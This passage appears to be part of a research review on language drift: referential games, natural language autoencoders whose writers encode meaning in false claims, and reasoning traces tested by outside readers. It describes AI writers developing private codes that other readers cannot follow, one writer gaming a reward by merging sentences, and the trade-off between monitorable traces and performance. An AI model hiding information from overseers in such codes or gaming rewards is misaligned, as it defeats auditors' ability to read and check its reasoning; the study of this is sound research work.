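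The fluency reward came from a separate language model, which scored how probable each message was as English. The reward recovered much of the lost BLEU score, mostly by repairing the grammar. On a second set of sentences, Lee and colleagues counted how often a word in the human translation also appeared in the message. With the fluency reward, this rate rose from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". It barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). In one example, the message for "an old man wearing a black jacket" was nearly grammatical and kept the old man and the jacket, but omitted the colour. Swaps like "punk" became rarer but still occurred, which is unsurprising because "a punk is sitting on a rock" is fluent English.

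Grounding added a check on meaning. A third network, trained on photographs with human captions, scored how well each message fitted the photograph that the French caption described, so the reward now included an outside reader. Together with the fluency reward, grounding raised the figure for verbs from 18% to 26% and for adjectives from 21% to 33%, and Lee and colleagues no longer found any swaps. Grounding by itself helped the English very little. Lee and colleagues point out that BLEU mainly measures surface form, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests another reason: a frozen reader does little to constrain a writer that is free to send it nonsense.

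The pairs under both constraints did better at German than the unconstrained pairs, so good German did not require drift, and the constraints helped training find a better solution. However, grounding needs something to check the words against, such as the photograph for a caption, and no photograph can play that role for a statement that a pupil forgets to carry in addition.

### Thirty listeners that learn along with the speaker

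*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having more partners prevents a speaker from developing a private code, as it might if such a code is a habit between two partners. The speaker and listeners used English colour words. They first learned from people's descriptions of colour samples, then trained further by playing referential games. The speaker played with 1, 5 or 30 listeners in turn, and each listener kept learning while it played.

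Zhang and colleagues measured two properties of the resulting vocabulary. *Convexity* is high when each word covers a compact region of colour space, so that a shade between two greens is also green. Human colour words tend to be convex. *Drift* is the distance between the typical colour the speaker gives a word and the typical colour people give it. They also varied the first stage of training by repeating examples of rare words until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples. The table gives convexity, then drift.

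| Listeners | No repetition | At least 100 examples | At least 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 / 39.7 | 0.22 / 35.1 | 0.20 / 27.1 |
| 5 | 0.28 / 42.0 | 0.30 / 37.4 | 0.26 / 28.5 |
| 30 | 0.31 / 49.2 | 0.37 / 37.7 | 0.26 / 27.7 |

More listeners made the categories more regular. They also moved the words further from human usage, at least when rare words got little or no extra practice. With 200 examples per word, the number of listeners made almost no difference to this drift. Both effects are small compared with the effect of playing the game at all, since drift was only about 10 after the first stage with no repetition. Practice with human examples reduced drift far more reliably than extra listeners did.

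Zhang and colleagues still judge 30 listeners with moderate repetition to be the most human-like setting overall, because they also weigh convexity, vocabulary size and informativeness. That is reasonable if the aim is to model how vocabularies evolve. For someone who wants to read the speaker's words, drift is what counts. (The total amount of play was the same in every setting, so each of the 30 listeners got only one pass through the data, and some of the extra drift may come from that.)

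Agreement among co-trained readers, however many there are, is therefore not evidence of plain meaning, because all of them can undo the same relabelling. Thirty readers trained with the writer that swaps two sentences about the room will agree with one another perfectly, and all of them will mislead a visitor who knows only English.

Wang and colleagues also used thirty listeners, and theirs pulled the speaker *towards* human words. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but the most likely explanation is that their listeners were frozen. These listeners had learned from captions, so the speaker had to use language they already understood. Zhang and colleagues' listeners also began with human data, but they could move away from it along with the speaker.

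In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), Michel, Rita and colleagues isolated this factor while trying to explain why larger populations had helped so little in earlier work. Chaabouni and colleagues had found no systematic benefit with up to 50 pairs, and *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) had found none from adding agents alone. Michel and colleagues showed that a listener who trains with several speakers can learn all their codes. As long as no two speakers use the same message for different things, training doesn't push the speakers towards a common language.

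In one experiment, 20 speaker-listener pairs formed a ring, and each pair also played with its two neighbours. On photographs, accuracy was 97% between agents that had trained together and 5% between agents that had not. The latter figure rose to 96% when each listener learned only from its own speaker, while speakers still earned rewards for being understood by the neighbours' listeners. On objects made of abstract attributes, the same change raised accuracy between agents that had not trained together only from 8% to 40%.

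Those strangers are not fully independent, because a chain of neighbours connects any two agents in the ring. A convention can spread around the whole ring and still mean nothing to agents outside it. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports a more demanding result, in which larger populations made separately trained groups easier for each other to understand. Its agents communicate by sketching, and a sketch can look like its object, which may give groups with no contact something to converge on. A word such as "green" doesn't look like what it means, so the result may not extend to text.

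### From small networks to large language models

In these experiments, ordinary training produced the kind of codes that the relabelling argument shows are possible, even when the networks began with real English and even when one partner couldn't change. The amount of drift is weak evidence of how much a large language model would drift. Lee and colleagues' translators were tiny by current standards, and their first training data came from TED talks, which are very different from photograph captions. A large model has far stronger habits of usage, and training also penalizes a system like TimeSRL or an NLA for moving away from them.

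That penalty is similar to Lee and colleagues' fluency reward and probably has the same weakness. It penalizes odd wording heavily but penalizes a common word used in a slightly wrong sense only lightly. A stronger model would detect that "punk" is an unlikely word for a toddler with a snack. It would have more trouble detecting that a summary used "struggles with fractions" for pupils who are merely slow at them, because both descriptions are plausible for any given pupil.

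Experiments with large models have begun to fill the gap, though some of them remove English on purpose. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two language models play a referential game with scrambled symbols, and only their prompts change. A code can then arise without any change to the weights, but a new reader can't try reading it as ordinary English. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) has a speaker model and a listener model refer to the same images repeatedly, and both can see the earlier rounds. A phrase can therefore acquire a special sense within a single conversation. An agent that rewrites its own notes after every step is in much the same position, and a reader who gets only the latest note has missed the steps in which a phrase acquired its special sense.

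Large models can also be hard to understand even when they haven't developed a private code. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites evidence that models that handle images and text describe objects very differently from people, adding needless detail and often failing to single out the right object. Training with simulated listeners made their descriptions more useful, especially when the reward depended on where a listener would look as each word arrived and not only on the listener's final choice. An outside reader may therefore fail on a large model's text because it is badly written. By contrast, a speaker that has adapted to one listener, as in Wang and colleagues' game, would at least do well with that listener.

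## Replacing the decoder trained alongside the writer

A new listener's low score may mean that the speaker uses a private code, that the text is poor, or that the new listener is worse at the game. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tries to distinguish these explanations for natural language autoencoders. It tests the claims in a description one at a time, with the original reconstructor and then with one that never trained with the writer. The tests use a small artificial world, where a program can mark every claim true or false.

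### A world of five-part stories

A program writes each story in this world by filling five blanks in a template from fixed lists of 20 names, 12 places, 12 objects, 8 activities and 8 endings, and adding some filler sentences. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories and then read its activation at one fixed point in each new story. By that point the name, place and object have appeared, but the activity and ending have not, so the activation can't contain those two. The model has to use the name again later and retains it, while the place and object fade. A second world, a marketplace with different lists and two templates, serves as a check that the results don't depend on one design.

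A writer and a reconstructor then trained on these activations as an NLA. They started from correct descriptions of whole stories, which taught the writer to name an activity and an ending every time, even though it has no way of knowing them. After that, the writer earned rewards for good reconstruction only. Dingeto scores a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ by its cosine similarity to the true activation $h$, rescaled so that 0 is the level reached with mismatched activations and 1 is perfect:

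$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

To test a claim $c$ in a description $z$, Dingeto changes that claim to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and measures how far the score drops:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}).$$

If the drop exceeds a threshold such as 0.05, the reconstructor relies on the claim. Dingeto calls such a claim "grounded", even if it is false. Both true and false claims occur among those the reconstructor relies on and among those it does not rely on. The results below are for one description that scored 0.94.

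| Blank | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet reached) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet reached) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Someone reading this description would get only the name right, but the reconstructor hardly uses the name. It relies on the false details (the market, the mirror and the painting), and most on the painting, which the activation could not have contained.

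All five standard training runs, three with stories and two in the marketplace, produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. The share of claims that the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Average scores were still between 0.71 and 0.86.

The number of possible descriptions suggests why. The five blanks allow 184,320 combinations, or about 17.5 bits, and the activity and the ending account for 6 of those bits. The activation has no activity or ending to report, but the writer still has to fill those blanks, and it earns reward for any choice of words that helps the reconstructor. For example, it might use "paint" to stand for a feature of the activation that none of the five blanks describes.

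### A second reconstructor

A false claim that helps the reconstructor is a private code only if other readers can't use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA sometimes named a particular Korean chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle. The claim is false, yet it would point any reader towards Korean history. They also found that deleting a false but relevant claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting an irrelevant one, and that deleting a true claim hurt more than deleting a false one.

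Dingeto therefore trained another reconstructor without showing it any of the pair's descriptions. This is an outside reader, although its language is limited to the small vocabulary of the artificial world. In the blanks that carried codes, the original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the claims, while the independent one relied on only 8% to 23%. The independent reconstructor still relied on the true claims. Its overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower than the original's.

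The second reconstructor scored lower overall, but it lost sensitivity only where the codes were. If it were simply worse at its job, it should have lost sensitivity to true and false claims alike. The pattern fits a reader that takes the words literally. If the description correctly places Mia in the forest, changing the forest to a market makes it worse. If it wrongly places her at a market, changing the market to some third place replaces one mistake with another, so the score should stay about the same on average.

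A reader that was bad at particular blanks would also produce a similar pattern if the true claims and the codes tended to be in different blanks. Dingeto's other experiments make this explanation unlikely for the blanks the model has already read. When Dingeto trained the story model to keep the contents of those blanks readable, an independent reconstructor relied on the claims in them every time.

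An independent reconstructor might handle true claims only because it learned from sentences built like the writer's, where, for example, the fourth noun is always the place. In a further control, Dingeto trained one on descriptions with different sentence frames and a different order of blanks, so that only the words filling the blanks were the same. Across three runs, the results stayed within about 0.05 of the earlier ones. The words themselves therefore carried over for true claims, and the codes stayed private even when the reader had learned a different template. The control doesn't cover habits that two readers might share because they come from the same base model.

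### Training the model that the text describes

Dingeto's remedy leaves the writer and the reader alone and changes the model whose activations they describe. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) attaches small linear predictors to that model while it trains. Each predictor has to recover some chosen content, such as the place in the story, from the activation. Their errors are added to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

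$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}.$$

This pushes the model to keep the chosen content in a form that is easy to read. In the artificial worlds, it raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on the resulting models named the chosen content correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced a code. The scores of the original and independent reconstructors differed by about 0.003.

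One explanation is that naming the true place is the most rewarding use of that blank once the activation clearly contains the place. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting Dingeto protected only some of the blanks, and the codes disappeared altogether instead of moving to the others as Dingeto had expected. Dingeto doesn't identify the reason.

The effect was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. With RECAP, 44% of the words the writer attributed to the passage were in it, compared with 6% without it. The gap between reliance and truth narrowed from 42 to 33 percentage points. Dingeto reports reader swaps only for the artificial worlds, so the remaining false words may be codes or may be hints that any reader could use.

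A *probe*, a simple linear reader fitted directly to the activations, did better than the writer's prose. Given one true and one false claim from the descriptions, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then had an adversary replace true words with false ones, choosing the false words that gave the best reconstruction score. The reconstruction score barely fell, but the RECAP probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

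RECAP protects only content chosen in advance, and it gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Content that is easy to read also may not affect what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation at the point in question, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The remedy may not be available for other kinds of textual state. For example, when the text summarises what a pupil knows, no one can train the pupil with an added loss term.

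Training the writer instead would be more convenient, but it did not work when Dingeto tried it on a public NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto rewarded the writer for claims that the reconstructor relied on. The reward rose, but an independent count of such claims did not. The writer had learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, which changed the units being counted.

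### A released autoencoder that relies on the gist

On ordinary web text, the same public NLA scored 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions and found that the reconstructor detectably relied on about 2% of them (4.2% with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% with 0.05 and 1.6% with 0.10).

These figures are lower bounds, since the test is not very sensitive. In one check, a test based on reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Repeating a fact would also hide reliance on it, because changing one mention leaves the others in place. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor instead inflated the apparent reliance about sevenfold, because it changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases and tended to rewrite the surrounding text in the rest. The published figures use a different editor, which made a clean change 99% of the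 time.

A claim that the reconstructor ignores can't be part of a code between it and the writer, so this NLA has a different problem from the artificial worlds. Most of the specifics don't seem to be in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. The writer gets the subject roughly right, which is enough for a good score, and fills in names and details that make little difference. This may partly explain why, as Denamganaï notes, an NLA started on implausible descriptions can reconstruct almost as well as a normal one.

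A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reaches the opposite conclusion using a home-made NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. Its author rewrote the descriptions in two ways, scored them again with the same reconstructor, and concluded that the "NLA loves the detail". Both findings could be right. A dozen details about Korean courts and kings may together let the reconstructor identify the passage's topic, even if changing any one of them makes almost no difference.

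For a text like this, an independent reader's overall success would show that the text conveys its general subject in plain language. It would give almost no information about the names and quotations, which are often what an auditor most wants to know.

### Rewording the text and keeping the reader

An easier test for private codes keeps the original reader and changes the wording. If the score stays high after paraphrasing, the reader can't have depended on the exact words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points in their descriptions, paraphrased them, and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing contradictory claims reduced it much more, but those changes also remove information. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden messages.

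Dingeto's results for the released Qwen NLA are similar.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Remove function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Remove content words | 0.04 |

A code in the choice between synonyms would produce a much larger drop in the fourth row. The smaller drops are hard to interpret because a paraphrase may lose some detail, or the reconstructor may be unused to the new style. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original passage instead of the description, it scored only 0.27, even though the passage completely determines the activation. Unfamiliar style accounts for part of that low score. A drop of 0.09 after paraphrasing could therefore be harmless, but a small code could also explain it.

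Rewording misses codes that operate on meaning. The original reader of the two exchanged sentences about the door and the lamp may have learned to reverse whatever they mean. If so, it will also reverse a paraphrase such as "The lamp isn't lit, and nobody has shut the door", and it could do the same in French. The story writer's "market" would probably survive translation too. Swapping the reader exposes such a code immediately, because the new reader hasn't learned it.

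Swapping the reader won't reveal regularities that both readers share, such as the habit of writing "stands open" when the lamp is off. Rewording "stands open" as "is open" removes that signal if whoever rewords it doesn't share the habit.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something close to this in practice. They built an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions in a passage and reconstructs the last activation. Its descriptions contained verbatim quotations averaging 11 tokens, compared with about 3 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. So an NLA could do fairly well just by quoting, because a similar model that reads the same words will compute a similar activation.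 A quotation is plain English, and an independent reconstructor would probably do well with it too. But it only gives an auditor the words of the passage and doesn't show how the model interpreted them. Paraphrasing the quotation would show how much the score depended on the exact words.

Both tests are meant for text that looks normal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start needed neither, because the text was visibly garbled. The writer in those runs had never been given an activation where a word usually goes, and it began by producing nonsense. The warm start prevented this, but the writing still got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably lead to hidden codes, although they haven't seen this happen.

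Neither test covers everything, so it makes sense to combine them by giving reworded text to an independent reader. In Denamganaï's reader swap on released NLAs, a reconstructor from another model family did no worse than Qwen's own on descriptions from Qwen's NLA, but Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage on descriptions from Gemma's. So codes are not inevitable in NLAs of realistic size, but a clean result for one NLA may not hold for another.

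### Readers that answer questions

A reader can answer questions instead of reconstructing activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA's descriptions to language models and asked about the passages behind them, such as an essay writer's native language, the period when a book was written, or a blogger's age. They had removed passages that gave away the answer. Qwen3-8B, the model whose activations the NLA describes, answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the passages under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions made information in the passages easier to use without adding any.

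Qwen3-8B had not trained with the writer, but the writer began as a copy of it, so the two may share habits of wording. Bazzani and Mossing also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a reader, which is a better check. But Opus is also connected to the writer, because another Claude model wrote the descriptions for the warm start.

In a harder test, the reader, Opus, had to judge whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Opus saw the description alongside 48 others, each labelled with whether the hint had made the difference. These labelled examples make Opus a retrained reader, even though its weights didn't change, and it could have learned from them that some odd turn of phrase tends to go with hints.

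All of these scores rose quickly during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, but the scores for dating books and for describing how Qwen solved mathematics problems fell, while reconstruction kept improving. So the original reader was getting better at using the descriptions while other readers were getting worse at answering those two kinds of question from them.

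Either a growing private code or a change of subject would produce this pattern. In a change of subject, the writer drops facts that matter to an auditor in favour of others that help reconstruction more. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this second explanation, which fits the continued rise in the other scores. Dingeto's method could help decide between the two by training an independent reconstructor and testing it on descriptions from several stages of training. A code would be the likelier explanation if the independent reconstructor fell further behind the original reconstructor as training went on. If it kept pace, the descriptions would still be in a shared language but would no longer cover what the questions ask about.

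## Giving one model's reasoning to another model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it answers. This *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, works much like a textual state. The model reads back the trace to predict an answer, so the same weights are both its writer and its original reader, as in TimeSRL and the text-adventure system. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps. By the relabelling argument, such a reward can't favour English over a code.

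Asking a second model to predict the first model's answer from the trace therefore tests for transfer. This test has two complications that a student summary doesn't. The trace usually ends by stating the answer, so any reader can copy "so the total is 42" even if every earlier line is in code. The second model also normally sees the question, so it may work out the answer without using the trace.

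### Copying the answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much of this transfer is copying. Three stronger open models wrote reasoning traces, and four weaker ones were given them along with the problem. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of the problems on their own. With complete traces, they came within 0.17 percentage points of the writers on average.

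Cheng and colleagues then cut each trace into ten segments and gave the readers longer and longer beginnings. When a reader had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first successes on AIME came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text, so almost all the apparent transfer of reasoning was the reader picking out a number. When the readers could continue reasoning before they answered, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared. Some of those successes probably didn't depend on the trace, because the readers can solve many of the problems alone, but accuracy generally rose as they saw more of it.

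In other tasks, the answer appears in the trace differently. ZebraLogic puzzles ask for a whole grid of facts. Readers that had to answer at once first got the grid right when, on average, 83% of its correct entries had appeared, while readers that could continue reasoning needed only 38%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge, the readers' scores differed before they had seen any of the trace, so much of their success came from what they already knew.

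### Agreement on wrong answers

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, used another model, o4-mini, to strip the reasoning traces of every sentence that stated an answer. Their main task was 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. Five open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, read one another's traces alongside the notes and the question.

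Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline, and up to 66% of the time when they shared a trace. The increase included agreement on wrong answers, which is the more informative part. Two models that can both do the calculation will often agree on the right value without reading anything. They have much less reason to arrive at the same wrong value unless the trace leads them there. (They might share a common mistake, but the baseline already includes agreement of that kind.)

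The accuracy scores also show how closely readers followed the text. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with an empty trace, but only 24% with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which itself scored 14%. GPT-OSS had clearly used the text, but a test that counted only better predictions would record this as a failure to transfer.

Deleting the answers lowered accuracy most for the weakest reader. The small Nemotron model answered 39% of questions correctly with complete GPT-OSS traces and 26% with the edited ones, while the two 32-billion-parameter readers showed no consistent drop. Deleting an answer still leaves the step just before it. If a trace about body mass index ends with "70 divided by 1.75 squared", any reader that can do the arithmetic will get 22.9. Its success shows that it used the last line as written, but gives no information about the lines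 above it.

The two models agreed more often when one of them had written the trace. A private code could cause this, but so could ordinary habits of calculation, since a model that finishes its own trace is likely to round numbers or make mistakes the same way it did before.

Pal and colleagues also trained two further writers on MedCalc-Bench by reinforcement learning and gave their traces to the same five readers.

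| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Both before and after training, the readers' accuracy with the DeepSeek model's traces was about 0.29, the same as their average with empty traces. But their agreement more than tripled after training, so training had made the traces steer different readers towards the same answers without making those answers more accurate. With Llama's traces, both accuracy and agreement rose.

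Agreement is a better measure than correctness of whether a text means what it says. A trace that sets out a mistake in plain English should lead a competent reader to the mistaken answer, and scoring for correctness would penalise the reader for understanding it. Pal and colleagues found that people also tended to prefer the traces that produced more agreement, although their survey asked people only to rate the traces, not to use them.

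### Withholding the question

The readers in both experiments could see the problem. A reader that already favours two or three answers needs only a slight cue from the text to settle on one, and that cue could come from a habit of wording that models share. Withholding the problem removes much of this help and makes the trace more like a student summary, whose reader never sees the record that the summary replaces.

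Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used this control. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model had five runs of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and five runs of supervised training on written solutions, for 30 runs in all. For each model, runs of the same kind differed only in random seed. They then cut the traces at every tenth of their length, from 0% to 90%, and gave the beginnings to three outside readers, small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The readers had to guess the trained model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

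The table gives the difference in agreement across all cut points as an area under the curve. A negative figure means traces were harder to read after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Because the two kinds of training produced models of different accuracy, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Readers and checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
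|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Runs with other seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Runs with other seeds, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller argue that Qwen was the exception because it had little to learn. Before training, it often gave the right answer but then invented further questions, and the score counted only its last answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems at first and had to find new ways of working, so Sullivan and Koller propose that language drifts when a model learns a task that is new to it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is one exception among three models, and Qwen was also far more accurate than the other two.

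In the last two rows, the readers are runs of the same model, trained by the same method with a different seed. For Llama and Gemma, these runs read one another's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the runs drifted in different directions, as separately trained pairs did in the referential games.

A less dramatic explanation is that all the supervised runs imitated the same written solutions, so they should predict one another's traces well even if reinforcement learning caused no drift. The outside readers have probably also seen many solutions in this style. To show that a run has a private code, an experimenter would need to test whether it guesses better from its own cut traces, without the question, than the other runs do from the same traces. Pal and colleagues compared their writers before and after reinforcement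 learning and found more agreement afterwards. The two results don't conflict, because reinforcement learning could make a model's traces clearer than before and still leave them harder to follow than traces that imitate written solutions.

Some of the published examples contain misused words. One question asks what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and answered $70. The question never gives the price of the dog, so "the dog" stands for the grooming, much as "punk" stood for a child in Lee and colleagues' translations. A reader without the question would believe the dog costs $70 and guess 70, which matches Llama's answer. Withholding the question therefore hides this kind of error, which a reader who knew the question could have noticed.

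In another example, Llama needed to subtract 2 from 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23", but its final answer was correct. If the trace stopped at the equals sign, a reader who took it literally would answer −23, and the disagreement with Llama's 23 would show that Llama was using its own notation.

A trace can also be unreadable to others because its writer doesn't use it. Sullivan and Koller checked for this with a shuffled-text baseline for the original reader, replacing each model's trace with one of about the same length that it had written for a different question. The probability the model gave its original answer usually fell a lot, for instance by 0.69 in one Llama run after reinforcement learning. In one supervised Gemma checkpoint it fell by only 0.05, so that model's answers barely depended on its trace.

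### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems about training in general. Let $P(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that people would write the trace $z$ and the answer $y$ for a question $x$, and let $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ be the model's probability of doing so. They define the language drift of the model as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

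The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when people often write things that the model almost never writes.

Theorem 1 states that reinforcement learning on final answers permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a policy that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, and then gives the right answer. It mixes the starting model with this policy and gradually increases the policy's share. The reward never falls, because the policy always answers correctly, but the probability of any other trace shrinks towards zero and the drift grows without limit. The relabelling argument changed only the form of the information in the text, but this policy may write a trace with no useful information, so the theorem covers empty traces as well as coded ones.

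Theorem 2 states that supervised training keeps drift below a finite limit. The trained model must fit its written examples at least as well as the starting model did, and a model that had almost stopped writing text of that kind would fit them very badly. The limit may still be high, and it depends on the examples, which need not be close to ordinary English.

By Theorem 3, any cap on drift also caps the reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ such that

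$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance.

The theorem doesn't establish that, because the definition of drift covers the answers as well as the traces. Suppose that people give the right answer 90% of the time after any trace, and that a model writes traces exactly as people do but gets the answer wrong only once in a thousand times. Its drift is

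$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37.$$

If the model errs once in a million times, the drift is about 1.06, and the drift goes to infinity as the error rate approaches zero. Every trace is still as readable as a person's, and the drift arises only because the model makes fewer mistakes than people do.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that on a problem too hard for people, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept the human traces and gave right answers would have to be using the words in a changed sense. That would be a private code, but the model could instead write the clear, correct solutions that people rarely find. This is also drift, since the model no longer produces people's failed attempts, but it doesn't make the text harder to read.

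Experiments are therefore needed to show whether making traces readable reduces performance, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet run them. They cite DeepSeek's finding that penalizing language mixing made its R1 model's traces more readable but worsened its performance. They note that bilingual people also mix languages, so this may have little to do with drift.

### Traces that skip steps

A trace can be written in ordinary English and still be hard to use because it leaves things out. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from *coverage*, whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output.

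Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a score that depends on both. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). They then gave two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, each question with the beginning of a trace to continue. The main score is the weak models' average accuracy over beginnings of every length. Some of the results follow, with accuracy and rank calculated over all three sets of questions.

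| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Transfer rank of 12 | Transfer score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.35 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 0.34 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a writer's accuracy and its transfer score, and conclude that the best models write some of the least useful traces. This fits the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, rank first and third for transfer. Calculated from the 12 overall ranks, the correlation is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

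Length is more closely related to transfer, with a correlation of 0.68. The GPT-OSS models write concisely, and a weak reader may be unable to fill in the steps they leave out. A private code would also give a low score, but the results can be explained without one. The two weak readers ranked the writers in much the same order, as did several stronger readers, so the ranking doesn't depend on one reader's peculiarities.

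These four designs block different routes to an easy success.

| Study | Final answer | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | kept, with its first appearance recorded | shown | correct answer |
| Pal and colleagues | deleted | shown | correct answer and, separately, agreement |
| Sullivan and Koller | partly removed by cutting off the end | withheld | agreement with the writer |
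| Roytburg and colleagues | kept, with a check on the text before it | shown | correct answer |

In the check by Roytburg and colleagues, a ranking based only on the text before the answer's first appearance agreed well with the main ranking (average correlation 0.84). They used only problems that the writers had solved, so a correct answer from the reader was also the writer's answer. This avoids penalising readers for following a mistake, but it also excludes cases where a reader repeats the writer's wrong answer, which would be evidence that it relied on the trace.

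Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, the flag was more often correct if the trace's writer had a high transfer score (a correlation of 0.90 for traces with deliberately inserted errors). On the science questions, no relationship remained once they controlled for length. A reader can check a line of algebra from the text alone, but a claim about chemistry may require knowledge that a small model doesn't have.

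Models tend to make better use of reasoning from their own family than from another. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that Llama and Gemma models often went wrong when they continued a trace begun by the other family. *CoT-X* (2025) found better transfer within the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families than between them, and DeepSeek-R1 traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek-R1 models. The family advantage could come from shared habits of wording or from a shared format for laying out the steps.

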